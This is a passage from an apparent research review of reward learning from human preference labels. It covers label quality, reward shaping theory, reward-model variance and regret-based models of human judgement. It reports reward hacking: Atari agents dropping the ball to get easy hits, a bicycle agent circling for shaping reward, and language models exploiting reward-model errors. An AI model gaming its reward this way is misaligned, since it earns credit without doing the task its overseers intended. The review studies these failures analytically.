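With IQL, the choice of labels made hardly any difference. With TD3BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, policies trained on crowd labels scored 23 points lower or 8 points higher than those trained on oracle labels, depending on the reward network. Since the labels were the same in both cases, neither result can be due to the labels alone. The CQL results also don't reproduce the large advantage for human labels that the DPPO experiments found with CQL.

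Scores from crowd labels varied widely with the choice of network, so it would be easy to pick out a result in which people beat an oracle. On hopper-medium, TD3BC with the transformer scored 99.4 from crowd labels, 62.9 from scripted labels and 60.4 from the task reward. With the simple network, it scored 48.0 from the same crowd labels. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored 22.7 from crowd labels with the transformer and 87.1 with the simple network.

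On Atari, crowd labels beat scripted labels in all five games that Yuan and colleagues tried. If the two kinds of label were equally good, crowd labels would win all five about 3% of the time. But three of the leads were tiny, and the one in Qbert could have been chance, given only three runs. The clear win was in Breakout, where the score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted labels.

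This is surprising because human labels did clearly worse than oracle labels in Breakout in 2018, when an agent could gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit. An offline learner has to stay near the recorded play, so it may have had less chance to do this. The score from the script's labels is also oddly low. DQN trained on oracle labels scored up to 100 in 2018, and training directly on the recordings reached 79.9, although with a standard deviation of 42. The crowd's labels may therefore have been compared with an unusually weak scripted result. Even so, this is the best evidence against the return claim in *Uni-RLHF*.

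In Enduro, the crowd led by only 191.5 to 189.5. This fits the explanation that people helped A3C in 2017 by getting it to start learning. The offline learner didn't need that help because it began with recordings of overtaking from an agent that had already trained for nine million steps.

### When people and the task reward want different things

Yuan and colleagues also trained agents to drive a simulated car and scored them by how often they reached their destination. This success rate is different from task return, so it doesn't test the claim about return. The task reward, which the researchers had adjusted repeatedly, combined eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal and penalties of 40 for a collision, 1 for changing lanes and 0.3 for each step.

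In a left turn across an intersection, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for the task reward. The standard deviation was 3 points in each case, so the difference is large even for three runs. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the agent trained on the task reward runs into a slow car ahead, while the agent trained on crowd labels stops and waits. In the other two scenarios, agents trained on the task reward had the highest success rate.

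The left turn is therefore evidence against the judgement claim, because most people would prefer the driver who arrives, regardless of the sum of the eight terms. Yuan and colleagues don't report the task return, so the result isn't evidence for or against the return claim. The better criterion may not have come from the crowd, because after training and filtering, the crowd's labels for this scenario agreed with the researchers' in 98% of cases.

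*PEBBLE*'s one-legged Walker is an earlier example of this kind. It has the same limitation as the 2017 Ant result, because the better criterion came from the researchers. Kim and colleagues, who include two of *PEBBLE*'s authors, later wrote the correction into their guide for Walker, which told labelers to mark down abnormal walking, such as "using only one leg", even if the robot travelled further.

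On walker2d-medium-expert, following that rule didn't lower task return. Agents trained on human labels scored 110.13, and those trained on scripted labels scored 109.99. Kim and colleagues didn't rate the gaits, so the two sets of agents may have walked differently without affecting the score. Their only human evaluation of finished agents was in AntMaze, and it compared different reward networks that were all trained on human labels. To test the judgement claim on Walker, someone would have to show people videos of both sets of agents, without saying which was which, and ask which walked better.

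## Why a less accurate labeler can train a better agent

Researchers use the task reward both to score the finished agent and to guide it during training, either directly or through an oracle's labels. A reward that works well for scoring can still be a poor guide. Enduro's points measure driving skill well enough, but an agent that has never overtaken a car learns nothing from them. A labeler who departs from the task reward is less accurate but may guide the agent better. The theory of reward shaping, most of it older than the 2017 experiments, explains when such departures help or harm the agent.

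### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, $s_0$ to $s_4$. It starts at $s_0$ and steps left or right, and stepping left from $s_0$ leaves it in place. The only reward is 1 point for entering $s_4$, which ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, so walking straight to the goal is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

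An agent that moves at random needs 20 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time. Until then, every step earns 0, whichever way it goes. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a goal 50 squares away takes 2,550 steps on average.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing what the agent should ultimately do. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

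$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this term if and only if it is optimal without it. It holds for any $\Phi$, as long as the state that ends an episode has potential 0.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path through the states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

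Every state in the middle of the path contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters and a minus sign when it leaves. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, only $-\Phi(x_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot change. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the result is the same. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal for the same reason.

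How much the extra reward helps depends on $\Phi$. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would collect from each state. In the corridor that is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first four squares, and 0 for the goal. The agent's total reward for each step is then:

| Square | Step right | Step left |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073 |
| $s_1$ | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154 |
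| $s_2$ | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| $s_3$ | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

A wrong step now lowers the agent's reward immediately, so the agent can learn which way to go throughout the corridor without having seen the goal. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use a rough estimate. For a grid on which four moves in five succeed, Klassen's slides describe dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, which gives about the number of steps needed, and using the negative of that number as the potential.

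The table also shows that agreement with the oracle can matter little. Suppose two labelers compare single steps in the corridor, the oracle by the task reward and the shaping labeler by the shaped reward. There are eight different steps, which make 28 pairs. The oracle prefers the step into the goal to each of the other seven steps and calls the remaining 21 pairs ties. The shaping labeler prefers every rightward step to every leftward step, ranks the leftward steps among themselves, and treats all rightward steps as equal, including the step into the goal. The two labelers agree on only 7 of the 28 pairs. But the shaping labeler's answers show the agent which way to go from every square, while the oracle's show it only at $s_3$.

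A reward fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, which is safe in a task without an end. Adding the same amount to every step of such a task is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state, so by the theorem it doesn't change which behavior is best. In the corridor, where the episode ends at the goal, adding more than about 0.11 to every step would mean the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues had removed episode endings from their tasks, which prevented this problem.

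### Bonuses that change the task

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding potential-based terms is the only change to the reward that is safe in every environment. Without more knowledge of the task, any other change could make a bad policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues later extended this result to characterise all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

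The corridor shows how an innocent bonus goes wrong. Go back to the original reward and add 0.2 points each time the agent enters $s_1$, to encourage it to set off. An agent that shuttles between $s_0$ and $s_1$ collects the bonus on every second step, while one that walks to the goal collects it once:

$$\text{shuttling: } \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 1.05 \qquad \text{walking to the goal: } 0.2 + 0.9^3 \approx 0.93$$

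Shuttling earns more than walking to the goal. Even an agent that had reached $s_2$ would do better to turn back, and the goal is close enough to be worth finishing only at $s_3$. If the bonus is below about 0.17, however, walking to the goal remains the best policy, and the agent still gets its early encouragement. A bonus that breaks the rule can therefore do harm, but it doesn't always.

A potential-based version of the same bonus would give $s_1$ a potential of 0.222 and every other square 0. Entering $s_1$ still adds 0.2, but leaving it subtracts 0.222, which is worth 0.2 after one step of discounting. The two cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

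Klassen's slides quote an older case in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The reward pits in the 2018 Atari study look like the same mistake, and the Pong and Breakout agents that dropped the ball to get an easy hit were repeating a similar loop.

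For labelers, the difference comes down to whether they judge progress or position. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, potential-based shaping changes the value of a clip to approximately

$$\sum_t r_t + \Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

A labeler who judges this way credits an agent for ending a clip in a better situation than it started in, and penalizes it by the same amount for the reverse change. Labelers following the instruction for Ant would instead prefer a robot that stood throughout a clip to one that lay on the ground and got up at the end. The extra term in potential-based shaping would have added more to the reward of the robot that got up.

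The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the Ant instruction was safe. The instruction probably worked because a robot can stand and run at the same time, so the bonus for posture never conflicted with speed for long. The labelers' penalty for deaths in Montezuma's Revenge has the same form, but the agent has to risk dying in that game.

### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping protects the best policy, but a learner that will never find the best policy gains little from that protection. It may do better with a reward whose optimal policy is worse, if it can actually learn that policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore turned the choice of reward into an optimization problem. Fix a learner and its training time. For each candidate reward $r$, let $J(r)$ be the task return the agent can be expected to collect when it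 learns from $r$. The optimal reward is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad J(r^*) \ge J(r_{\text{task}}) \ \text{ if } r_{\text{task}} \in \mathcal{R}$$

The inequality holds because the best member of a set $\mathcal{R}$ is at least as good as any other member. The claim that some other reward is often strictly better requires evidence.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score, which they call fitness, rises by one for every step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to the score, but a thirsty animal can't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions that depended on hunger and thirst. Many led to a higher score than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalized thirst.

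The penalty worked best at 0.04, when being fed was worth up to 1 point, and only a narrow range around that value beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Under some rewards, the animal focused so much on avoiding thirst that it rarely ate. It learned with Q-learning, which Singh and colleagues describe as certain to find the best policy for its reward given unlimited time. Even a learner with that guarantee can therefore benefit from a different reward within a finite life.

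Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attributed the benefit to the learner's limitations. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. They added a reward bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, and searched for the best weight for it. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, and one that planned eight or more steps ahead already behaved optimally with the task reward. At planning depths in between, the bonus helped, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead would have.

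In a second version, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. Trained on the task reward, the bird ate about 0.00001 worms per step, while a bird moving at random ate 0.006. With the best reward Sorg and colleagues found, it ate 0.0745, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that remembered where it had already looked. The bonus gave the bird a reason to search systematically, which the task reward did not, because the bird planned as if its observations were complete.

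Their last experiment, which is closer to the robot tasks, uses Acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The task reward subtracts a point for each step until the arm succeeds. The best training reward in the search was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it beat the task reward with every version of the learner except the coarsest. Like the Ant instruction, it rewards a posture that the task reward doesn't.

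These results remove the theoretical basis for treating the oracle as an upper bound on return. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limitations would gain nothing from replacing the task reward. A limited learner might do better with another reward, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a reward fitted to oracle labels will train it better than one fitted to human labels. Which of the two is better can also depend on the learner, as it may have in Enduro, where DQN learned from oracle labels and A3C didn't.

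The argument doesn't establish whether people will find the better reward. Singh and colleagues found theirs by training agents on thousands of candidate rewards and measuring the score each time. The contractors never saw a score, and together they produced only one candidate per run. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties was useful, which suggests that a single candidate could easily fall outside the useful range. Good rewards can also be found without human labelers. Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is learning.

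These experiments all used small, simple worlds and learners without deep networks. They show that a different reward can help, but not how often it helps in Atari games or on robots with many joints.

### How labels on clips spread credit

Some reward shaping may occur even if no labeler intends it. Christiano and colleagues suspected this when agents trained on oracle labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the task reward. Such shaping could result from how the network learns from comparisons.

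A label applies to a whole clip, and the formula for the predicted preference contains only the clip's summed reward. When the network makes a small correction after a comparison, the loss pushes the reward of every step in the first clip in the same direction and with the same force:

$$-\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial\, \hat r_t} = \mu(1) - \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]$$

Suppose one clip from the corridor shows the agent walking from $s_1$ to the goal in three steps, and another shows it staying near $s_0$. The oracle prefers the first. If the network initially gives every step the same reward, it predicts a 0.5 probability that the first clip is preferred, so each step of the walk gets an upward push of 0.5. Two of those steps earned no reward in the task, but they get credit because they are in the same clip as the step that did. This credit guides the agent towards the goal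 from further away.

More comparisons reduce the effect. If the agent steps from $s_1$ to $s_2$ in a clip that never reaches the goal, the oracle will label that clip a tie with the loitering one, and training on the tie pulls the two sums back together. With every possible comparison and a network that could tell all steps apart, the spare credit would disappear. But labels are few, and Christiano and colleagues also used regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting the labels too closely. If the penalty applied to the squared rewards instead, one reward of 1 would add 1 to the penalty, while three rewards of a third would add only a third in total, so spreading the reward out would make the penalty smaller. In a deep network the penalty affects the rewards less directly, so this is only an analogy.

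Credit reaches only the steps that share a clip with the reward. Of all the 25-step clips that contain a given reward, 80% also contain the step five before it, 20% contain the step twenty before it, and none contain a step 25 or more before it. In a game whose first reward takes hundreds of steps to reach, credit therefore falls far short of the opening steps. Whatever the agent does just after scoring also gets credit. This may do little harm if play after a point looks like play at any other time, because other clips will then correct the error.

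When Christiano and colleagues compared clips with single steps on the robots, agents learned much less from 700 oracle labels on single steps than from 700 on clips. The researchers judged that matching the clip results with single steps would take significantly more comparisons. This fits the idea that clips help by spreading credit. However, a clip also contains more behaviour than a single step, so each label on a clip provides more information. Most of the robots also earn reward for speed at every step, so spreading credit should help them less than it would in a game where points are rare.

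Other researchers treat the same effect as a defect. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the plain sum over a clip with a weighted one, using expert behaviour to set the weights so that the important steps get most of the credit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that longer clips make it harder to tell which step mattered but show more combinations of events. A reward that is less faithful to the task may be easier to learn from, but it also gives the agent another way to earn reward without doing the task. This is because credit for being near a goal has the same weakness as the bonus at $s_1$.

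Credit spreading can explain why a learned reward sometimes beats the task reward, but it works with oracle labels too, so it can't explain why human feedback beat them on Ant.

### Accuracy and reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent argument that applies directly to the accuracy of a learned reward. It studies language models, which companies commonly train with a version of the same method. The learned reward, called a reward model, rates written answers instead of clips, and a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

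Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy ignores the distance between the answers. They measure that with the reward variance, where $\pi$ is the language model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The variance is low if the language model's likely answers all get nearly the same reward. For example, a language model might write three answers equally often and a fourth, excellent one hardly ever. One reward model rates them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, which is the right order. Another rates them 0.4, 0, 0.8 and 1, which puts the first two in the wrong order. The second reward model's variance over the three likely answers is 1,600 times as high, and it gives a much clearer training signal in favor of the third answer.

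Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of order

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

averaged over the training prompts. In the example, this minimum is about 12 times as long for the accurate reward model. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own. The second theorem goes further. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement as slow as one likes, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. By the third, a reward model that teaches one language model well can be nearly useless for another, because the two write different answers.

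Razin and colleagues caution that high accuracy doesn't in itself make a reward model bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly. Accuracy also matters more for some methods than for others. If a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, only how it ranks them matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

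All three theorems make the simplifying assumptions that rewards stay within fixed limits, updates are very small, and the learner has exact gradients, which give the precise direction that improves its reward. Real learners estimate this direction from samples. The second and third theorems also assume that every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, so learning about one answer has no effect on similar ones.

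Experiments with ordinary sampling agreed with the theory. Razin and colleagues used one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and fitted several others to comparisons that ArmoRM had labeled. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on each reward model. The fitted reward model with the highest variance (0.63, compared with 0.26 for ArmoRM) ordered only 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a fitted reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the advantage faded and the true reward could fall, because the language model began to exploit the reward model's errors.

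After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy that also included accuracy on other models' answers. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate with a low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

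Two other 2025 papers build on the result. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* adjusts rewards to raise their variance, and *ReDit* does so by dithering them (adding small random disturbances). Both overstate the theory. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* credits it with showing that higher variance makes training faster, and *ReDit* calls training time "inversely proportional" to variance. The first theorem only sets a minimum training time, so it proves that low variance makes training slow, not that high variance makes it fast. In Razin and colleagues' own experiments, one publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every language model they tried and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise to match.

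How much of this applies to the 2017 cases depends on the learning algorithm. The theory covers policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise reward. A3C, the learner used on Enduro, is one of them. Enduro's reward is flat for a beginner, since nearly everything a beginner does earns zero, and labelers who rewarded progress would have raised the variance. The theorems don't apply to DQN, which is not a policy gradient method. They also explain less about Ant, which was trained with TRPO. Razin and colleagues note that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, or an entropy bonus can in theory overcome the flatness. TRPO is closely related to natural policy gradient, and Christiano and colleagues also gave it an entropy bonus.

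## What people express when they compare clips

An oracle adds up the reward inside a clip. A person watching the same clip can also see that the agent is about to do badly, or that it has made a mistake that hasn't lowered its reward yet. If people's labels reflect this, they could shape the learned reward without anyone intending it. The main experiments on how people judge an agent took place in small grid worlds, where the researchers could work out the best action in every position.

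### Praise depends on what the agent did before

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between punishment (scolding or a mild electric shock) and reward (praise and treats), and the researchers coded its position from −50 to 50.

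The dog followed a script that depended on the trainer's group. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the trainers rated the same first step. The median rating was 24 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −23.5 if it had already been taking the detour, and −18 if it had been taking the best route. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but its averages, spreads and test statistics suggest about 15 to 20 in each group.

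A fixed reward function can't produce this pattern, because it gives the same step the same value every time. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the ratings resemble an advantage measured against the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent would collect from state $s$ if it carried on as usual, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the return if it first took action $a$. The detour is an improvement for a dog that usually walks through the green squares, but it is worse than what a dog that knows the best route would usually do. The detour was worse than the best available action in all three groups, so the trainers who praised it were using a lower standard.

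The trainers rated single steps, though, rather than comparing clips. A shifting standard matters less in a comparison. If two clips of the same agent start in the same state, the reward the agent would usually have earned from there is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which clip is better.

### Reward collected and chances lost

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests two accounts of how people compare clips. The first is the one built into the 2017 method, in which a person's choice depends on the summed reward of each clip. In the second, it depends on regret, which is how much the agent's decisions in the clip cost it compared with the best possible play. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

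$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best possible play would collect from $s$. The first term is what the agent could have had at the start. The bracket contains what it collected plus what it can still get. Regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. Both accounts use the same formula to turn the difference between two clips into a probability, but under the second the clip with less regret is the likelier choice.

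The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and a crash is imminent when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes from a dangerous position with a scrape. Suppose that a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5:

| Clip | Best possible return at the start | Reward in the clip | Best possible return at the end | Regret |
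|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

An oracle labels the first clip as better because 0 is greater than −5. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the second, and most people probably would too.

To study how people compare clips, the researchers used a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Either event ends the game. Each move costs 1 point, or 2 on brick, while a coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. The subjects learned these values as amounts of money, played the game themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of 143 people, 58 failed a test of the rules and another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

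Regret predicted these answers better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for summed reward, so neither predicts individual choices well. But summed reward can't explain why, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

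The size of the gap may be different for ordinary clips, because the researchers chose many pairs on which the two accounts disagree. They also collected a second batch of pairs to help the summed-reward account. Without that batch, the reward functions it produced led to worse play than random moves. Both accounts led to near-optimal play with all the data, but regret did so more often with small sets of labels.

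Labels that follow regret also contain information that an oracle's labels lack. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 points and a coin flip for a larger prize, an oracle's labels don't show whether to take the flip. In games of chance, regret depends on the decision rather than its result. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the coin flip when the prize is 100, even in a clip where the flip loses, and prefers the sure 10 when the prize is 11. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons, such labels are always enough to identify the best policies, even if the labeler never makes a mistake.

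Later papers have built on the finding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to simulate human labels, on the grounds that labels based on summed reward don't match people's judgements. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people also judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue. *SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret account assumes people know or can estimate the advantage, and proposes a model between the summed-reward and regret accounts that requires them to know less. The delivery game was hard enough that players often couldn't have known the best move, so at most they were following a rough estimate of regret.

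### Learning an advantage and using it as a reward

If people judge by regret, researchers who fit a reward network with the usual formula are making a wrong assumption about the labels. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what the network then learns. When actions have predictable results, the advantage of an action over the best available one is

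$$A^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Adding it up over a clip cancels every value except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0) = -\text{regret}(\sigma)$$

If a labeler judges by regret, the formula from the 2017 method therefore holds with $A^*$ in place of the learned reward. With enough labels, the network's output approaches $A^*$ plus an arbitrary constant, and the agent then trains on an advantage as if it were a reward.

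The mistake can help the agent because $A^*$ equals the task reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the ideal potential. The shaped rewards in the five-square corridor are exactly these advantages, with the discount factor included, so the shaping labeler was judging by regret.

Knox and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning in 100 random grid worlds. The agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated regret labels than from the true reward. Because the labels were simulated, this shows only what would follow if people judged by regret.

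The learned reward can have the same best policy as the true reward even if the labeler misjudges the agent's prospects. If $U(s)$ is the labeler's estimate of those prospects from state $s$, the learned reward approaches $r_t + U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$. By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the added terms don't change the best policy as long as $U$ is zero wherever an episode ends. The same holds for labelers who measure the agent against its current habits, as the dog trainers did, if those habits stay the same while the labels are collected. Once the agent improves, old and new labels reflect different standards, and the guarantee no longer applies.

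### When the advantage misleads the agent

Knox and colleagues found that the learned advantage is safe to use as a reward if the best action in every state gets exactly zero. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the learned advantage may not meet this condition, which matters in tasks that can end at different times.

If each step in the same corridor instead has a reward of −1, with no discounting and no reward for reaching the goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. If the network's output is 1.5 too high, a forward step earns 1.5 points and a step back loses 0.5. The agent can then gain 1 point every two steps by walking back and forth indefinitely, whereas walking from the start to the goal earns 6 points and ends the game.

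If the output is too low, every step lowers the agent's score, so the agent heads for any exit it can reach quickly. Suppose the output is 4 too low, and an exit right next to the start has an advantage of −10 because it means failure. Leaving through that exit scores −14, while taking the four steps to the goal scores −16, so the agent takes the failure exit.

In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents trained with the learned advantage as their reward to agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which agent did better depended, as predicted, on whether the total reward of the most rewarding loop was positive or negative. When the clips included some that continued with zero reward after an episode had ended, the learned values for the best actions moved closer to zero. Knox and colleagues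 prefer to choose the action with the highest learned advantage rather than use the advantage as a reward.

In tasks without endings, like those used in 2017, errors can mislead the agent only if they are uneven. If the best action gets 0.3 near a ladder and 0 everywhere else, the agent can collect more reward by staying near the ladder.

People might also fail to subtract the value of the starting state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models them as adding the expected value of a clip's last state to its reward. Under this model, a clip that starts and ends beside the ladder gets as much credit for the ladder as one in which the agent has just walked up to it. A network fitted to such labels could learn to reward being near the ladder. On the delivery data, reward learning based on regret did at least as well as learning based on this kind of judgement, which suggests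 that those subjects took the starting state into account.

### How instructions change people's judgements

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow one account or the other. They used a similar delivery game and compared each changed procedure with a control group:

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
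|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| People learned to calculate it beforehand | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| People learned it in one game and labeled another | 10 | Significant | None |
| The question had a different wording | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

Showing people the numbers shifted their answers, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. In the third experiment, the training in regret may have failed because it tired people out, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect, but it also had less room to improve their answers. The untrained group's answers already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained to use summed reward fitted summed reward. This is a second sign, in a different game, that people lean towards regret when nobody tells them how to judge.

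In the wording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved people towards summed reward. That question resembles the instruction in 2017 and 2018 to judge only what the clip shows. But the effect in the delivery game was small, so the instruction may not have changed the contractors' labels much.

Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's total reward, but their volunteers didn't always choose the clip with the higher total. The researchers show one pair and report that in comparisons like it, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They don't say how often this happened. An indirect movement wastes time, so regret could explain part of this preference. But clumsiness doesn't necessarily reduce the reward, and a labeler who objects to it may want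 something the task reward doesn't measure.

### Regret in the 2017 and 2018 cases

The regret account fits the labels that Christiano and colleagues describe in Enduro. Suppose the agent passes no cars in either of two clips, but closes in on the next car in one and crawls in the other. The oracle labels the clips a tie. But if playing time is limited, the crawling agent has lost points it could have scored later. At the scoring rate of the 2018 expert, wasting a whole clip loses roughly 2 points, so a labeler who judges by regret prefers the agent that is catching up.

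Regret explains the Ant result less well, even though human labels won there too. In the invented example of an upright robot that creeps and a fallen one that slides faster, both finish in the posture they started in, so neither has improved its prospects relative to the other. The fallen robot collected more reward and therefore has less regret, so a labeler who judges by regret would prefer it, as the oracle does. The contractors' guide required them to choose the upright robot. That written instruction explains the Ant labels better than a natural tendency to judge decisions does.

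Regret explains only part of what the labelers did in Pong and Breakout, where Ibarz and colleagues found agents dropping the ball to get an easy hit. No action can have an advantage above zero, so a good hit and a winning shot both get zero if they are the best available moves. That could explain why labelers didn't put points first. But dropping a ball that the agent could have reached has a negative advantage, and no later hit can make up for it. If the labelers had judged clips by regret, the trick would have lowered the agent's total reward. They must have valued hits for their own sake, unless the network caused the error by giving positive reward around easy hits.

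The deaths that labelers punished in Montezuma's Revenge are harder to classify. A player has a limited number of lives, so dying from a bad jump leaves fewer chances to continue, which the score doesn't reflect. A labeler who judges by regret would punish that death, but wouldn't punish a risk worth taking just because it went wrong. A short clip may not show whether the jump was careless or necessary, and contractors who judged only what they saw would have marked it down in either case.

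The reward pits have two possible explanations. Labelers may have given credit for moving in a promising direction but failed to remove that credit when the agent turned back, as regret requires. Or they may have judged consistently, and the network may have learned values that were too high in a few places. The labels could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether people marked down an agent that walked away from a ladder it had just approached.

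No published study appears to have fitted the regret or summed-reward account to the labels from 2017 or 2018. Besides the labels, a researcher would need an estimate of $V^*$ for each clip's first and last state. A DQN agent trained on the game score could provide a reasonable estimate for Enduro. Getting one for Montezuma's Revenge would be much harder, because few agents of that period played well enough to show what a good player could still achieve from a given state.
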